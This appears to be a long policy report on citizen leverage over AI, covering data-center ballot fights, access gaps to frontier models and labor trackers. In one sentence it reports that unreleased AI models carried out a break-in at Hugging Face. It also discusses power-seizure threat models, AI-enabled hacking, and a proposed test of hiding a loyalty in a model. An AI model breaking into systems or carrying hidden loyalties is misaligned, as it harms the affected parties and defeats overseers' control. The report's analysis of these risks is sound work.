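All three American contracts happen to expire in 2030. The writers' contract ends on May 1, the actors' on June 30 (Association of Talent Agents, *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement*, 2026), and the dockworkers' on September 30. If the writers and actors lose protections they won in 2023 while the dockworkers keep theirs, the most likely explanation will be that studios, unlike ports, can run without their workers.

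## Local opposition to data centers

A town can refuse a data center even if the developer needs no workers from the town. AI companies need land, water, power lines and permits, and local people have some say over all of these. A zoning board can refuse to rezone farmland for industry. State utility regulators decide what a data center pays for electricity and who pays for new power lines. Neighbors can sue, and in many places they can put the matter on a ballot. Strikes lose their force once machines can do the work, but leverage over land and electricity could grow as AI companies look for more sites.

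### What voters decided in November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centers in 40. The table groups those 40 results by legal effect, using the list in Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (2026).

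| Effect of the vote | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Bans all data centers | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Bans most data centers, or only large ones | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Pauses construction for six months | 3 | Maine |
| Introduces zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Requires a public vote on certain large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Requires financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
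| Rejects a particular site or agreement | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Expresses an opinion only | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio |

Nearly a quarter of these results are not legally binding, and each of the others covers only one town or county. But the bans are strict. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four Ohio towns banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power. The largest AI campuses use more than 1,000 megawatts.

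The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. About 75% of voters rejected extra reviews for large industrial projects, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). Applied Digital was already building a $3 billion data center there, so residents knew fairly well what they were voting on.

A vote can also come too late to stop a project. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted about two to one for what Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, describes as the first measure of this kind in the country. It requires voter approval of tax incentives for future projects, but it doesn't affect the $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle that provoked it. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers by 86% to 14%, early enough to stop at least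 one project that was almost ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

### How many projects opponents stop

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project run by 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company. The 2025 total below comes from Fortune (2026), and the figure for the latest quarter comes from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

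| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Data Center Watch's researchers search local news, government filings, petitions and social media for disputes. They count a project as blocked if officials refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to opposition, and as delayed if the developer is behind schedule but still seeking approval. In their first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, blocked projects made up only $18 billion of the total. A $750 million campus in Fort Worth counted as delayed because its site plan still needed approval, even though the city council had approved its zoning.

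According to the same report, opposition alone does not explain these delays, since regulation, infrastructure, access to utilities, economic incentives and market conditions also affect each project. Data Center Watch sells detailed reports to people worried about political risk, so it gains if the risk looks large. That is a reason to prefer narrower counts, but not to dismiss its figures. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts only projects that opponents stopped. It found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the investment halted in that quarter at about $64 billion.

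The number of opposition groups more than doubled, from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later (Fortune, June 2026). By the end of June there were 843, so the rapid growth may be over, perhaps because every state except Hawaii already had at least one group.

### A project stopped in Arizona and one built in Michigan

The largest blocked project in Data Center Watch's first report was a $14 billion campus that the developer Tract planned on the edge of Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona. Neighbors objected to the height of the buildings, the noise and the strain on local resources, and pressed officials not to rezone the land. Tract withdrew in May 2024. Three months later it announced a similar project elsewhere in Buckeye, near the airport. This time it had talked to officials first and had the mayor's support. The new site covered more than 2,000 acres, and Tract expected it to attract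 about $20 billion of investment.

The residents kept the data center away from their homes, but their opposition did not reduce the amount of computing power planned for the area. Data Center Watch counts a new proposal nearby as a separate project, so its total of blocked investment still includes the $14 billion, even though Tract only moved.

In September 2025, the elected board of Saline Township, a farming community near Ann Arbor, Michigan, voted 4 to 1 not to rezone land for a data center. Construction of the $16 billion project began weeks later, according to Fortune. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners had sued within days of the vote. Under Michigan law, a town can't completely exclude a type of land use for which there is a demonstrated need, and the township had little money for a long court case. It settled in October. Related Digital agreed to limit noise and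 water use and to pay about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and community projects. In December, the state's utility regulator approved the electricity contracts without the full hearing that Michigan's attorney general had requested.

The payment was less than 0.1% of the project's cost. Saline will also collect property taxes from the site, but by refusing, the township got very little more than a willing town would have. Residents therefore can't count on the courts to help them, because developers can go to court too and usually have more money.

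### Why each town's leverage depends on other towns

An example with invented numbers helps explain both outcomes. Suppose a finished data center would earn its owner $1 billion a year, and residents can delay it by a year. Fighting them would cost the developer $1 billion, so it should be willing to pay them almost that much to agree. But if a willing town nearby could have a site ready with only three months' delay, moving would cost the developer $250 million, and it would not pay more than that to stay. If every suitable town refused, its limit would go back up to $1 billion.

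Restrictions that spread from one place to the next could give residents much more leverage than any single town has. Local governments have begun to restrict data centers before a developer proposes one in their area. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes how Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, banned construction through 2031 to protect its water supply, although nobody had proposed a project there.

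Developers can still go to states or countries that want them. They can also build their own power plants, which avoids the wait for a grid connection and removes the objection that residents will pay for new power lines. PBS reports that data centers have set off the largest boom in gas-fired power plants ever. But a gas plant also needs permits, and it gives neighbors something else to object to. Moving abroad doesn't always avoid opposition either. TechSpot reports similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa. An authoritarian government that wants data centers could promise developers much less trouble from residents.

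### Laws that override local refusals

State governments can take decisions about data centers away from towns, because towns generally have only the powers that states give them. A 2025 West Virginia law stops counties and towns from applying their zoning and noise rules to large data centers that the state has certified, so residents lost the power to refuse them. Residents also lost much of the money they might have bargained for, because the county where a data center stands gets only 30% of the property tax from it, and most of the rest goes to the state.

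Other states could follow, as some already have for wind and solar power. In 2023, Illinois and Michigan limited local governments' power to block large wind and solar projects, after many counties had blocked them. Legislators in those states decided that a national or global goal mattered more than a county's objections, and supporters of AI could make the same argument about competition with China.

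So far, though, many states have moved to restrict data centers or let local governments restrict them. South Dakota passed a law that lets local governments regulate or ban data centers, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation. New York's governor ordered a one-year ban on large new data centers, and in August the Republican governor of Texas paused new grid connections for them and ordered an audit. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted proposals for statewide moratoriums in 14 states, from members of both parties.

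The federal government is more sympathetic to developers. In September, President Trump said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). The Energy Department has offered developers federal land, where local zoning generally doesn't apply, and in October 2025 it asked federal regulators to take charge of connecting very large electricity users to the grid. In a December 2025 order, Trump sought federal legislation to override many state AI laws, but he exempted most state rules on data center infrastructure and did not propose a general override of local decisions.

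### How much opposition has slowed construction

Developers still announce far more data centers than opponents stop. *Q4 2026 Data Center Activity Report* (Hispa, 2026) counts 819 new American projects through October 2026, more than the 764 announced in all of 2025. That is about 246 per quarter, so opponents stopped roughly one project for every fifteen announced when they stopped 16 in the third quarter. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different companies and both include small buildings and enormous campuses as one project each. Many of the announced projects will also fail for reasons unrelated to local opposition.

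The losses were also small in 2025 when measured in electricity. Opponents canceled projects that would have used 4.7 gigawatts, while analysts expect American data centers to need 106 gigawatts by 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). But if opponents canceled that much every year for a decade and none of it moved elsewhere, the total would be 47 gigawatts. The effect of opposition depends mostly on how many canceled projects reappear somewhere else, as Tract's did, which none of these trackers reports.

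Data center construction reached a record in the first half of 2026, and only 1.4% of the space in the main American markets was vacant, according to the property company CBRE in Vincent (2026), *CBRE*. Delays are expensive when so many customers are waiting, which gives residents more leverage. CBRE also found that local approvals, as well as power supply, now limit where companies can build.

It is harder to say how many projects are late and why. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported an estimate that up to half of the projects due worldwide in 2026 could be delayed, partly by shortages of power and grid equipment. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputes such claims, although it has found serious delays at particular sites, including a site for Oracle that has slipped to 2029. When a project has no power supply, people may credit a town's hearing with a delay that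 would have happened anyway.

### What politicians did about it

Local anger reached national politics because Republicans and Democrats share it. In Data Center Watch's first report, 55% of the politicians who publicly opposed large projects in their districts were Republicans. Republicans more often objected to tax breaks and Democrats to environmental damage, but both worried about the electricity grid. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) reports that by mid-2026, more than 70% of Americans opposed building data centers in their own area.

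Several candidates who campaigned on data centers won in the 2026 midterms. The most important was Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat elected governor of Texas, who promised to keep a moratorium on construction until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Curi (2026), in *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, reports that Texas accounts for 41% of the new American capacity expected in 2028. The winners in Ohio and Georgia also favor restrictions, and nearly two thirds of the new capacity expected in 2028 could face delays. Most data centers due in 2027 are already under construction, so any effect on total capacity should appear in 2028 or later.

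Democrats did well across the country, mainly because voters were angry about the cost of living, so these victories don't prove that data centers decided the elections. In September, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently affects who wins. The effect is clearer in some small towns. In 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every town council member on the ballot who had supported an Amazon data center. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials over a $100 million data center project in 2023, and the new board canceled it.

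### What this means for citizen leverage

Local opposition to data centers supports the continuity account. Ordinary people with no special skills have made some of the world's richest companies withdraw, and politicians in both parties have changed their positions in response. As the account predicts, these people used zoning boards and elections, which existed long before AI.

But the displacement account doesn't predict that people would already have lost this power in 2026. Ohio's voters still do most of the state's work and pay most of its taxes, so their state government still has strong reason to listen to them. The November results are therefore not much more likely under one account than the other. Similar wins would be much stronger evidence against the displacement account if they came after AI had replaced many of these voters at work.

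This leverage is also narrow and partly temporary. Residents can bargain hardest before they grant a permit. After a data center opens, they can still tax it or regulate its water and power use, but closing it is much harder. Keeping a data center out protects a town's water supply but not its jobs, because an AI system running in another state can still do the work of the town's accountants.

By 2030, national data center capacity should show whether residents can slow the industry or only relocate it. If states with moratoriums lose projects while total American capacity grows as fast as forecasters expected, developers have moved to other states. If the total falls well short of forecasts while companies still have the money and electricity to build, opposition is a likely cause. If AI investment crashed, the total alone could not show whether opposition had slowed construction, so researchers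 should also follow individual canceled projects to see whether they reappear.

The terms residents get will be another sign of their leverage. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) found that developers tend to offer benefits late, in reaction to opposition. If towns could routinely win lower electricity bills or a yearly share of a data center's revenue, their leverage would be worth far more than Saline's $14 million. A revenue share would also give towns income that doesn't depend on anyone needing their residents' work, provided the state couldn't take it away.

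State laws that override local vetoes would be the best test of the displacement account, especially in states that come to rely on data centers for revenue. One such law would prove little, because a state might override its towns for ordinary reasons, as Illinois did for wind farms. But it would be hard to reconcile the continuity account with the evidence if the states most dependent on AI revenue were the ones that took away local vetoes and kept most of the money, and their voters reelected the legislators responsible despite strong public opposition. Texas will provide an early case in 2027, when its legislature has to decide what replaces the moratorium.

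## Who can use the strongest AI models

Even if a town keeps out a data center, its residents have no say over who uses the AI models that run elsewhere. A small group could seize power more easily if it had access to much stronger AI than the people who might resist. In late 2026, access is unequal in three ways.

Developers use models that they don't sell, which creates an internal gap. They also give some products only to customers they have approved, which creates a selected-access gap. The open-weight gap is the lead that the best closed models, which people can use only on the developer's terms, have over open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run.

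Either the internal gap or the selected-access gap could give a few people the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. Open-weight models limit how long such an advantage can last, because a developer can't take back a model that thousands of people have copied.

### The models companies keep for themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer think the companies can release these models safely. Staff are debating whether to keep the most capable future models for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones.

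The public has seen a little of what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also carried out the break-in at Hugging Face.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many months their internal models are ahead of the public ones. In August 2026, Anthropic's risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and generating data. It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Three months later, Mills' sources described a much larger gap. The models may have improved quickly in between, but employees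 who worry about safety are also more likely to talk to a reporter, so their accounts may not be typical.

Competition limits any one company's lead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). This makes it harder for one company to dominate the others, but it doesn't help the public if they all hold back their best models.

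Companies also have a strong financial reason to release models. Anthropic, for example, can't meet its computing commitments without selling a great deal of AI. The financial reason to release a model would weaken if the model became worth more for doing research inside the company than as a product. Mills describes a proposal for companies to keep the strongest models to themselves and sell products for business, science and mathematics. People could then benefit from the models' work, but the companies would decide which problems they worked on.

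Delays can narrow or widen the gap between the models a company's staff can use and those its customers can use. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model holds back both groups. But the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). If its staff keep using models that customers can't buy, that pause widens the gap, even if there are good reasons for it.

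### Approved customers

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations to secure their own software. Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. It was less clear that the model was much better in practice at finding new ones.

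On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Approved customers therefore had a head start of about two months on most uses. They still have an advantage, with no fixed end date, on the requests that Fable 5's safeguards pass to a weaker model.

OpenAI took a similar approach in September. It said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. It planned to release the model widely but at first give only trusted testers access to its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

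### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of general ability and, for each open-weight model, finds the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

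The gap in hacking ability is about twice as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well in October 2026 as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. The estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI.

These estimates differ mainly because they measure different skills, but also because Epoch AI published its figure before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. That release may not have narrowed the hacking gap much. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights.

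The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model, sometimes by accident, to do well on questions they have seen, so public tests may understate how far behind open-weight models are. Another index gives a much more favorable result than Raschka's. In October it ranked Kimi above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

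The UK's AI Security Institute found a shorter gap in hacking between open-weight and frontier models than Epoch AI did, although it tested slightly older open-weight models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. So open-weight models are probably several months behind for most purposes.

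These figures all understate the developers' lead because they leave out the time a company uses a model privately before selling it. If that time were three months, an open-weight model three months behind the public version would be six months behind the company.

When AI improves faster, a lead of the same number of months also becomes a larger lead in capability. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal about six months of progress at the old pace. Fully automated research could increase this effect much more, which is why Forethought worries about leads of only a few months.

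### Chips and the supply of open-weight models

The strongest open-weight models come from China, so American chip policy affects the size of the open-weight gap. On November 19, 2026, a US rule took effect that requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using data centers abroad to access Nvidia chips without importing them. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

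Suppose a developer is two months behind the leaders each time it releases a model. If it releases one every six months, its lag grows from two months to eight between releases and averages five. If it releases one a year, the lag grows to fourteen months and averages eight. The chip rule could therefore widen the gap by slowing releases, even if each new Chinese model were as close to the leaders as before. Releases from other developers in the meantime would offset some of this effect.

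American developers could replace only part of what Chinese companies provide. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December. If all the Chinese open-weight models became unavailable, the gap on Raschka's measure would grow from about three months to about six.

The rule is obviously meant to slow a rival state, which has nothing to do with American citizens' leverage. It is probably very weak evidence about whether anyone in Washington wants exclusive access to strong AI. But it could leave people everywhere more dependent on a few American companies.

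### Two ways to read a restriction

When a company holds back a model that is good at hacking, it may be keeping a dangerous tool from criminals. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in a test by Epoch AI. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out which flaws they repaired. In October, a wave of serious software flaws became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) sees it as the moment when the hacking risks of AI began to materialize.

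Limiting these abilities to people with good intentions only delays their spread by several months, but the delay helps if companies use it to repair their software. Uren (2026) therefore went too far in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that it was already too late for such limits.

The same restriction could also leave a few people with abilities that nobody else can match or inspect. A company's executives might use an unreleased model to find flaws in a government's computers when the government's defenders have nothing as good. The restriction alone doesn't show which reading is right, so the likelihood ratio between the seizure and continuity accounts is close to 1.

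The terms of the restriction are more informative. A company that wants to protect the public should restrict mainly the dangerous abilities, let outsiders test the model, and loosen the limits when defenders have caught up. Project Glasswing fits this fairly well, since a version of the model went on general sale within about two months. Restricting a model to internal use fits less well. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and it doesn't protect the public from the people inside the company.

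Open-weight models give journalists and opposition parties AI that no company can withdraw, and let researchers test the same copy for years, but they give rulers the same independence. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could at least refuse to supply Claude on the terms the government wanted. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't need a supplier's permission, and its engineers can train the model not to refuse. A small gap between open-weight models and the strongest closed ones therefore makes a company less likely to seize power but may help a government that already has police and soldiers.

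### Who decides

For the most part, AI companies choose who can use their models. In June 2026, some of President Trump's allies in the technology industry disagreed about how much say the government should have. Investors and executives wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions about access, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). LawAI, a legal research group, criticizes the use of legal powers that were not designed for frontier AI and give affected companies no due process. It wants Congress to legislate. Members of both parties have introduced a bill, which has not become law.

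Case-by-case decisions about model releases are worrying under the seizure account, whoever makes them, because an official with no clear rules to follow can approve a friendly company's release and delay a rival's, or ask for something in return for approval.

Governments mostly receive documents about the strongest models, and sometimes get to test them. California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and evaluations of their models, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. California also requires large developers to send state officials regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally, but it exempts those summaries from its public records law, so voters can't see them.

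In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Amodei proposed much stricter rules on November 30. Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they start developing it and again before they use it internally. A federal agency or a licensed private auditor would check their work and stage mock cyberattacks to see whether thieves could steal the weights. The government would also block models that become more capable without becoming safer, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026).

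In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Under the proposal, a company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

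These rules would help outsiders check the strongest models more than use them. Evaluators could notice that executives were using an unreleased model to plan a political campaign, for example, but the executives' opponents would still have weaker AI. Outside checks would still be a real improvement, because secrecy makes several of the routes to power that Forethought describes much easier. The waiting period would also keep a company from extending its lead as quickly.

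But the proposals could make an executive coup easier if the auditors answered to the president. A president who could block models and choose the auditors would have a lot of power over AI companies, and might use it to reward the obedient ones. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws, which would help because the president doesn't control state regulators.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants to slow down. That is a good reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, but not a good argument against letting outsiders inspect Anthropic.

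### Does cheap AI give citizens leverage?

The public has more access to AI than ever. More than a billion people use it, and prices have fallen steeply. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged business customers $30 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $60 per million of output. Willison reports that Moonshot charges $2 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far more capable model. Today's models often produce much more text per task, so the cost of completing a task has not always fallen as fast.

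This is good evidence that access to AI isn't already limited to a small group. A union can use a cheap model to read a company's accounts, and a town can use one to check a developer's claims about water. But these uses mostly help people exercise leverage they already have, and a chatbot can't, for example, make striking workers harder to replace.

Citizens also have leverage over AI companies as customers, because they can stop paying. Their payments matter less to a company that gains more from using its best model than from selling it, so this leverage would weaken too if the gap grew between the models companies use internally and the ones they sell.

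Computing power is much harder to share out than access to models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, and about 10% in China. Within the United States, a few companies own much of it. Even open-weight models need expensive hardware. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. Most people who use such a model will have to rent someone else's computers.

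Two opponents with the same model can therefore still be very unequal. Economists often describe contests between unequal spenders with this formula:

chance of winning = a^r / (a^r + b^r)

Here a is one side's spending, b is the other's, and r measures how much extra spending helps. Suppose a tenants' group spends $1,000 on AI and a property company spends $10 million. The tenants have about a 0.01% chance of winning if r is 1, and about a 28% chance if r is 0.1.

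In a dispute over one lease, r is probably low, because the tenants need only one good reading of the contract and the company gains little from having it read a thousand times. r is probably much higher for searching millions of lines of code for flaws, watching a whole city or doing AI research. These tasks would also matter most in a seizure of power, so cheap access will help citizens more in everyday disputes than in a struggle over who governs.

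### What access could look like by 2030

The thresholds in this table are rough judgments.

| Gap | Late 2026 | Would favor the seizure account | Would favor the continuity account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Unknown | More than a year, with no independent testing | A few months, with independent evaluators inside every leading company |
| Selected access | About two months for most uses, longer for hacking | Permanent, with access for a president's staff but not for legislators, courts or auditors | Limited to dangerous abilities, with published rules on who qualifies |
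| Open-weight | About three months in general ability, four to seven in hacking | Two years or more | Under a year |

A large open-weight gap would be weak evidence by itself, because it could also happen under the continuity account. Chinese developers might lose access to chips, or companies might decide that giving away expensive models is bad business. A large internal gap that nobody outside could inspect would be much harder to explain under that account, especially if the company had stopped trying to sell its best models.

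Researchers could also measure these gaps by experiment instead of counting months. One team would use a developer's strongest internal model to hide a loyalty in a test system, and another would try to find it with the best publicly available AI. If the second team usually succeeded in 2030, outsiders could still check the leading companies, however many months behind they were, but if it almost always failed, even a short gap would be dangerous.

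Narrow gaps in access to the strongest models would count against the seizure account but not the displacement account. An employer can replace its staff without exclusive access to a model, and cheap models that anyone can download would let more employers do so sooner. If open-weight models stayed within a few months of the best closed ones while labor's share of income fell fastest in the industries that used them, that would favor displacement over the other two accounts.

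## What public trackers measure and what they miss

Anyone can look up how many American businesses use AI, whether the mix of jobs is changing and which countries are becoming less democratic. Nobody publishes how many officers a government needs to clear protesters from a square, or how much AI companies use the models they haven't released. Public data are therefore much better for detecting early displacement than early preparations for a seizure of power, and a lack of alarming data about a seizure is weak evidence that nobody is preparing for one.

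### How many businesses use AI

The U.S. Census Bureau's business survey is the most frequently updated official source. It divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six groups, and each group answers every 12 weeks, so new results come out every two weeks (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026.

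Businesses also report whether they expect to use AI within six months, which gives some early warning. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to, and economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use by the end of June was in line with that share.

The U.S. Census Bureau keeps changing its question about businesses' use of AI, which will make it hard to compare 2030 with earlier years. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether businesses used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. It then asked about any business function, and the figure rose to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). In September 2026 President Trump signed an order called *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. Because of it, the Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and gives artificial intelligence as the former name, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S.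 Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The share of businesses that don't know whether they use it has since risen to 13.9%, although nobody has established a link to the new name, according to IBTimes UK (2026), in *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

Other sources give much higher rates of use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) says more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026. That figure appears to come from customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, and they may not be typical.

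Adoption figures also depend on whether firms are weighted by size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. The weighted figure is more useful for judging leverage because it measures the share of workers whose employer has at least started using AI.

Using AI also doesn't necessarily mean needing fewer people. Tabarrok reports that when the Bureau asked how AI had affected total employment over six months, 2.3% of businesses said it had increased, 2.0% said it had decreased and 95.7% saw no change. A count of businesses could miss a large loss of jobs. Suppose 99 firms have ten employees each and one has 10,000. If the large firm cuts 1,000 jobs, only 1% of firms report a decrease, but 9% of the jobs are gone. Small and large firms gave similar answers, so the count probably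 isn't missing many job losses yet.

### Holes in the official record

The federal shutdown of October 1 to November 13, 2025 interrupted the business survey, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. It also stopped the monthly household survey, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025.

Participation in the household survey was already falling before that, from about 90% of the households approached in 2013 to fewer than 70% in 2025. Even with full participation, the survey would be too small to show much about narrow age groups in the jobs most exposed to AI, according to a review published by Brookings. The best American evidence on young workers therefore comes from the payroll company ADP, which has no duty to keep sharing its records.

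Economists need good price data to tell whether pay is rising in real terms, but in 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting consumer prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo because it lacked the resources. In August of that year, Trump fired the Bureau's commissioner after a weak jobs report. The firing doesn't show that anyone has changed the figures, but a government that dislikes a number can cut the survey's budget or reword the question instead of falsifying the result.

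States can fill some of the gaps. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026), developed with the state's employment department, uses unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job losses. The data cover nearly everyone who applies for benefits, not just a sample. But graduates who have never been hired usually can't claim, and employers have so far reduced hiring more than they have fired people.

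In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers the share of staff who use AI and how businesses expect their workforce to change by 2030. The American survey would be more useful if it regularly included both questions.

### Trackers run by universities and institutes

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks how quickly people's occupations are changing. It uses a dissimilarity index:

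D = ½ × the sum over all occupations of |share of workers now − share of workers before|

If clerks and nurses each made up half of a workforce, and clerks fell to 45% while nurses rose to 55%, D would be 5%, because 5% of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. Two of the people behind the tracker explain in a Brookings article that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would work in the occupations most at risk. They found broad stability in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A 2026 update still found no connection between AI use and employment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

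This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval, but the index can miss a loss of leverage. If the numbers of clerks and nurses both fell by a tenth, D would be zero. It would also be zero if every clerk kept her job but could no longer ask for a raise because her employer had software that could replace her.

Stanford's AI Index is a broad yearly reference on AI research, investment and use, but much of its data on business use comes from McKinsey's surveys. A separate Stanford group, the Digital Economy Lab, publishes *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and a set of AI Economic Indicators, which are more useful for tracking displacement.

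Equitable Growth, a Washington research group, runs a searchable database of studies on AI and work. The group's guide, *Navigating the research on the impacts of AI* (2026), is especially helpful on exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could affect. The table gives four scores for computer programmers.

| What the score measures | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between tasks and AI patents | 94 | More tasks that AI could automate than in 94% of occupations |
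| Overlap between human and AI abilities | 1.272 | A relative score; manicurists and pedicurists get 0.034 |
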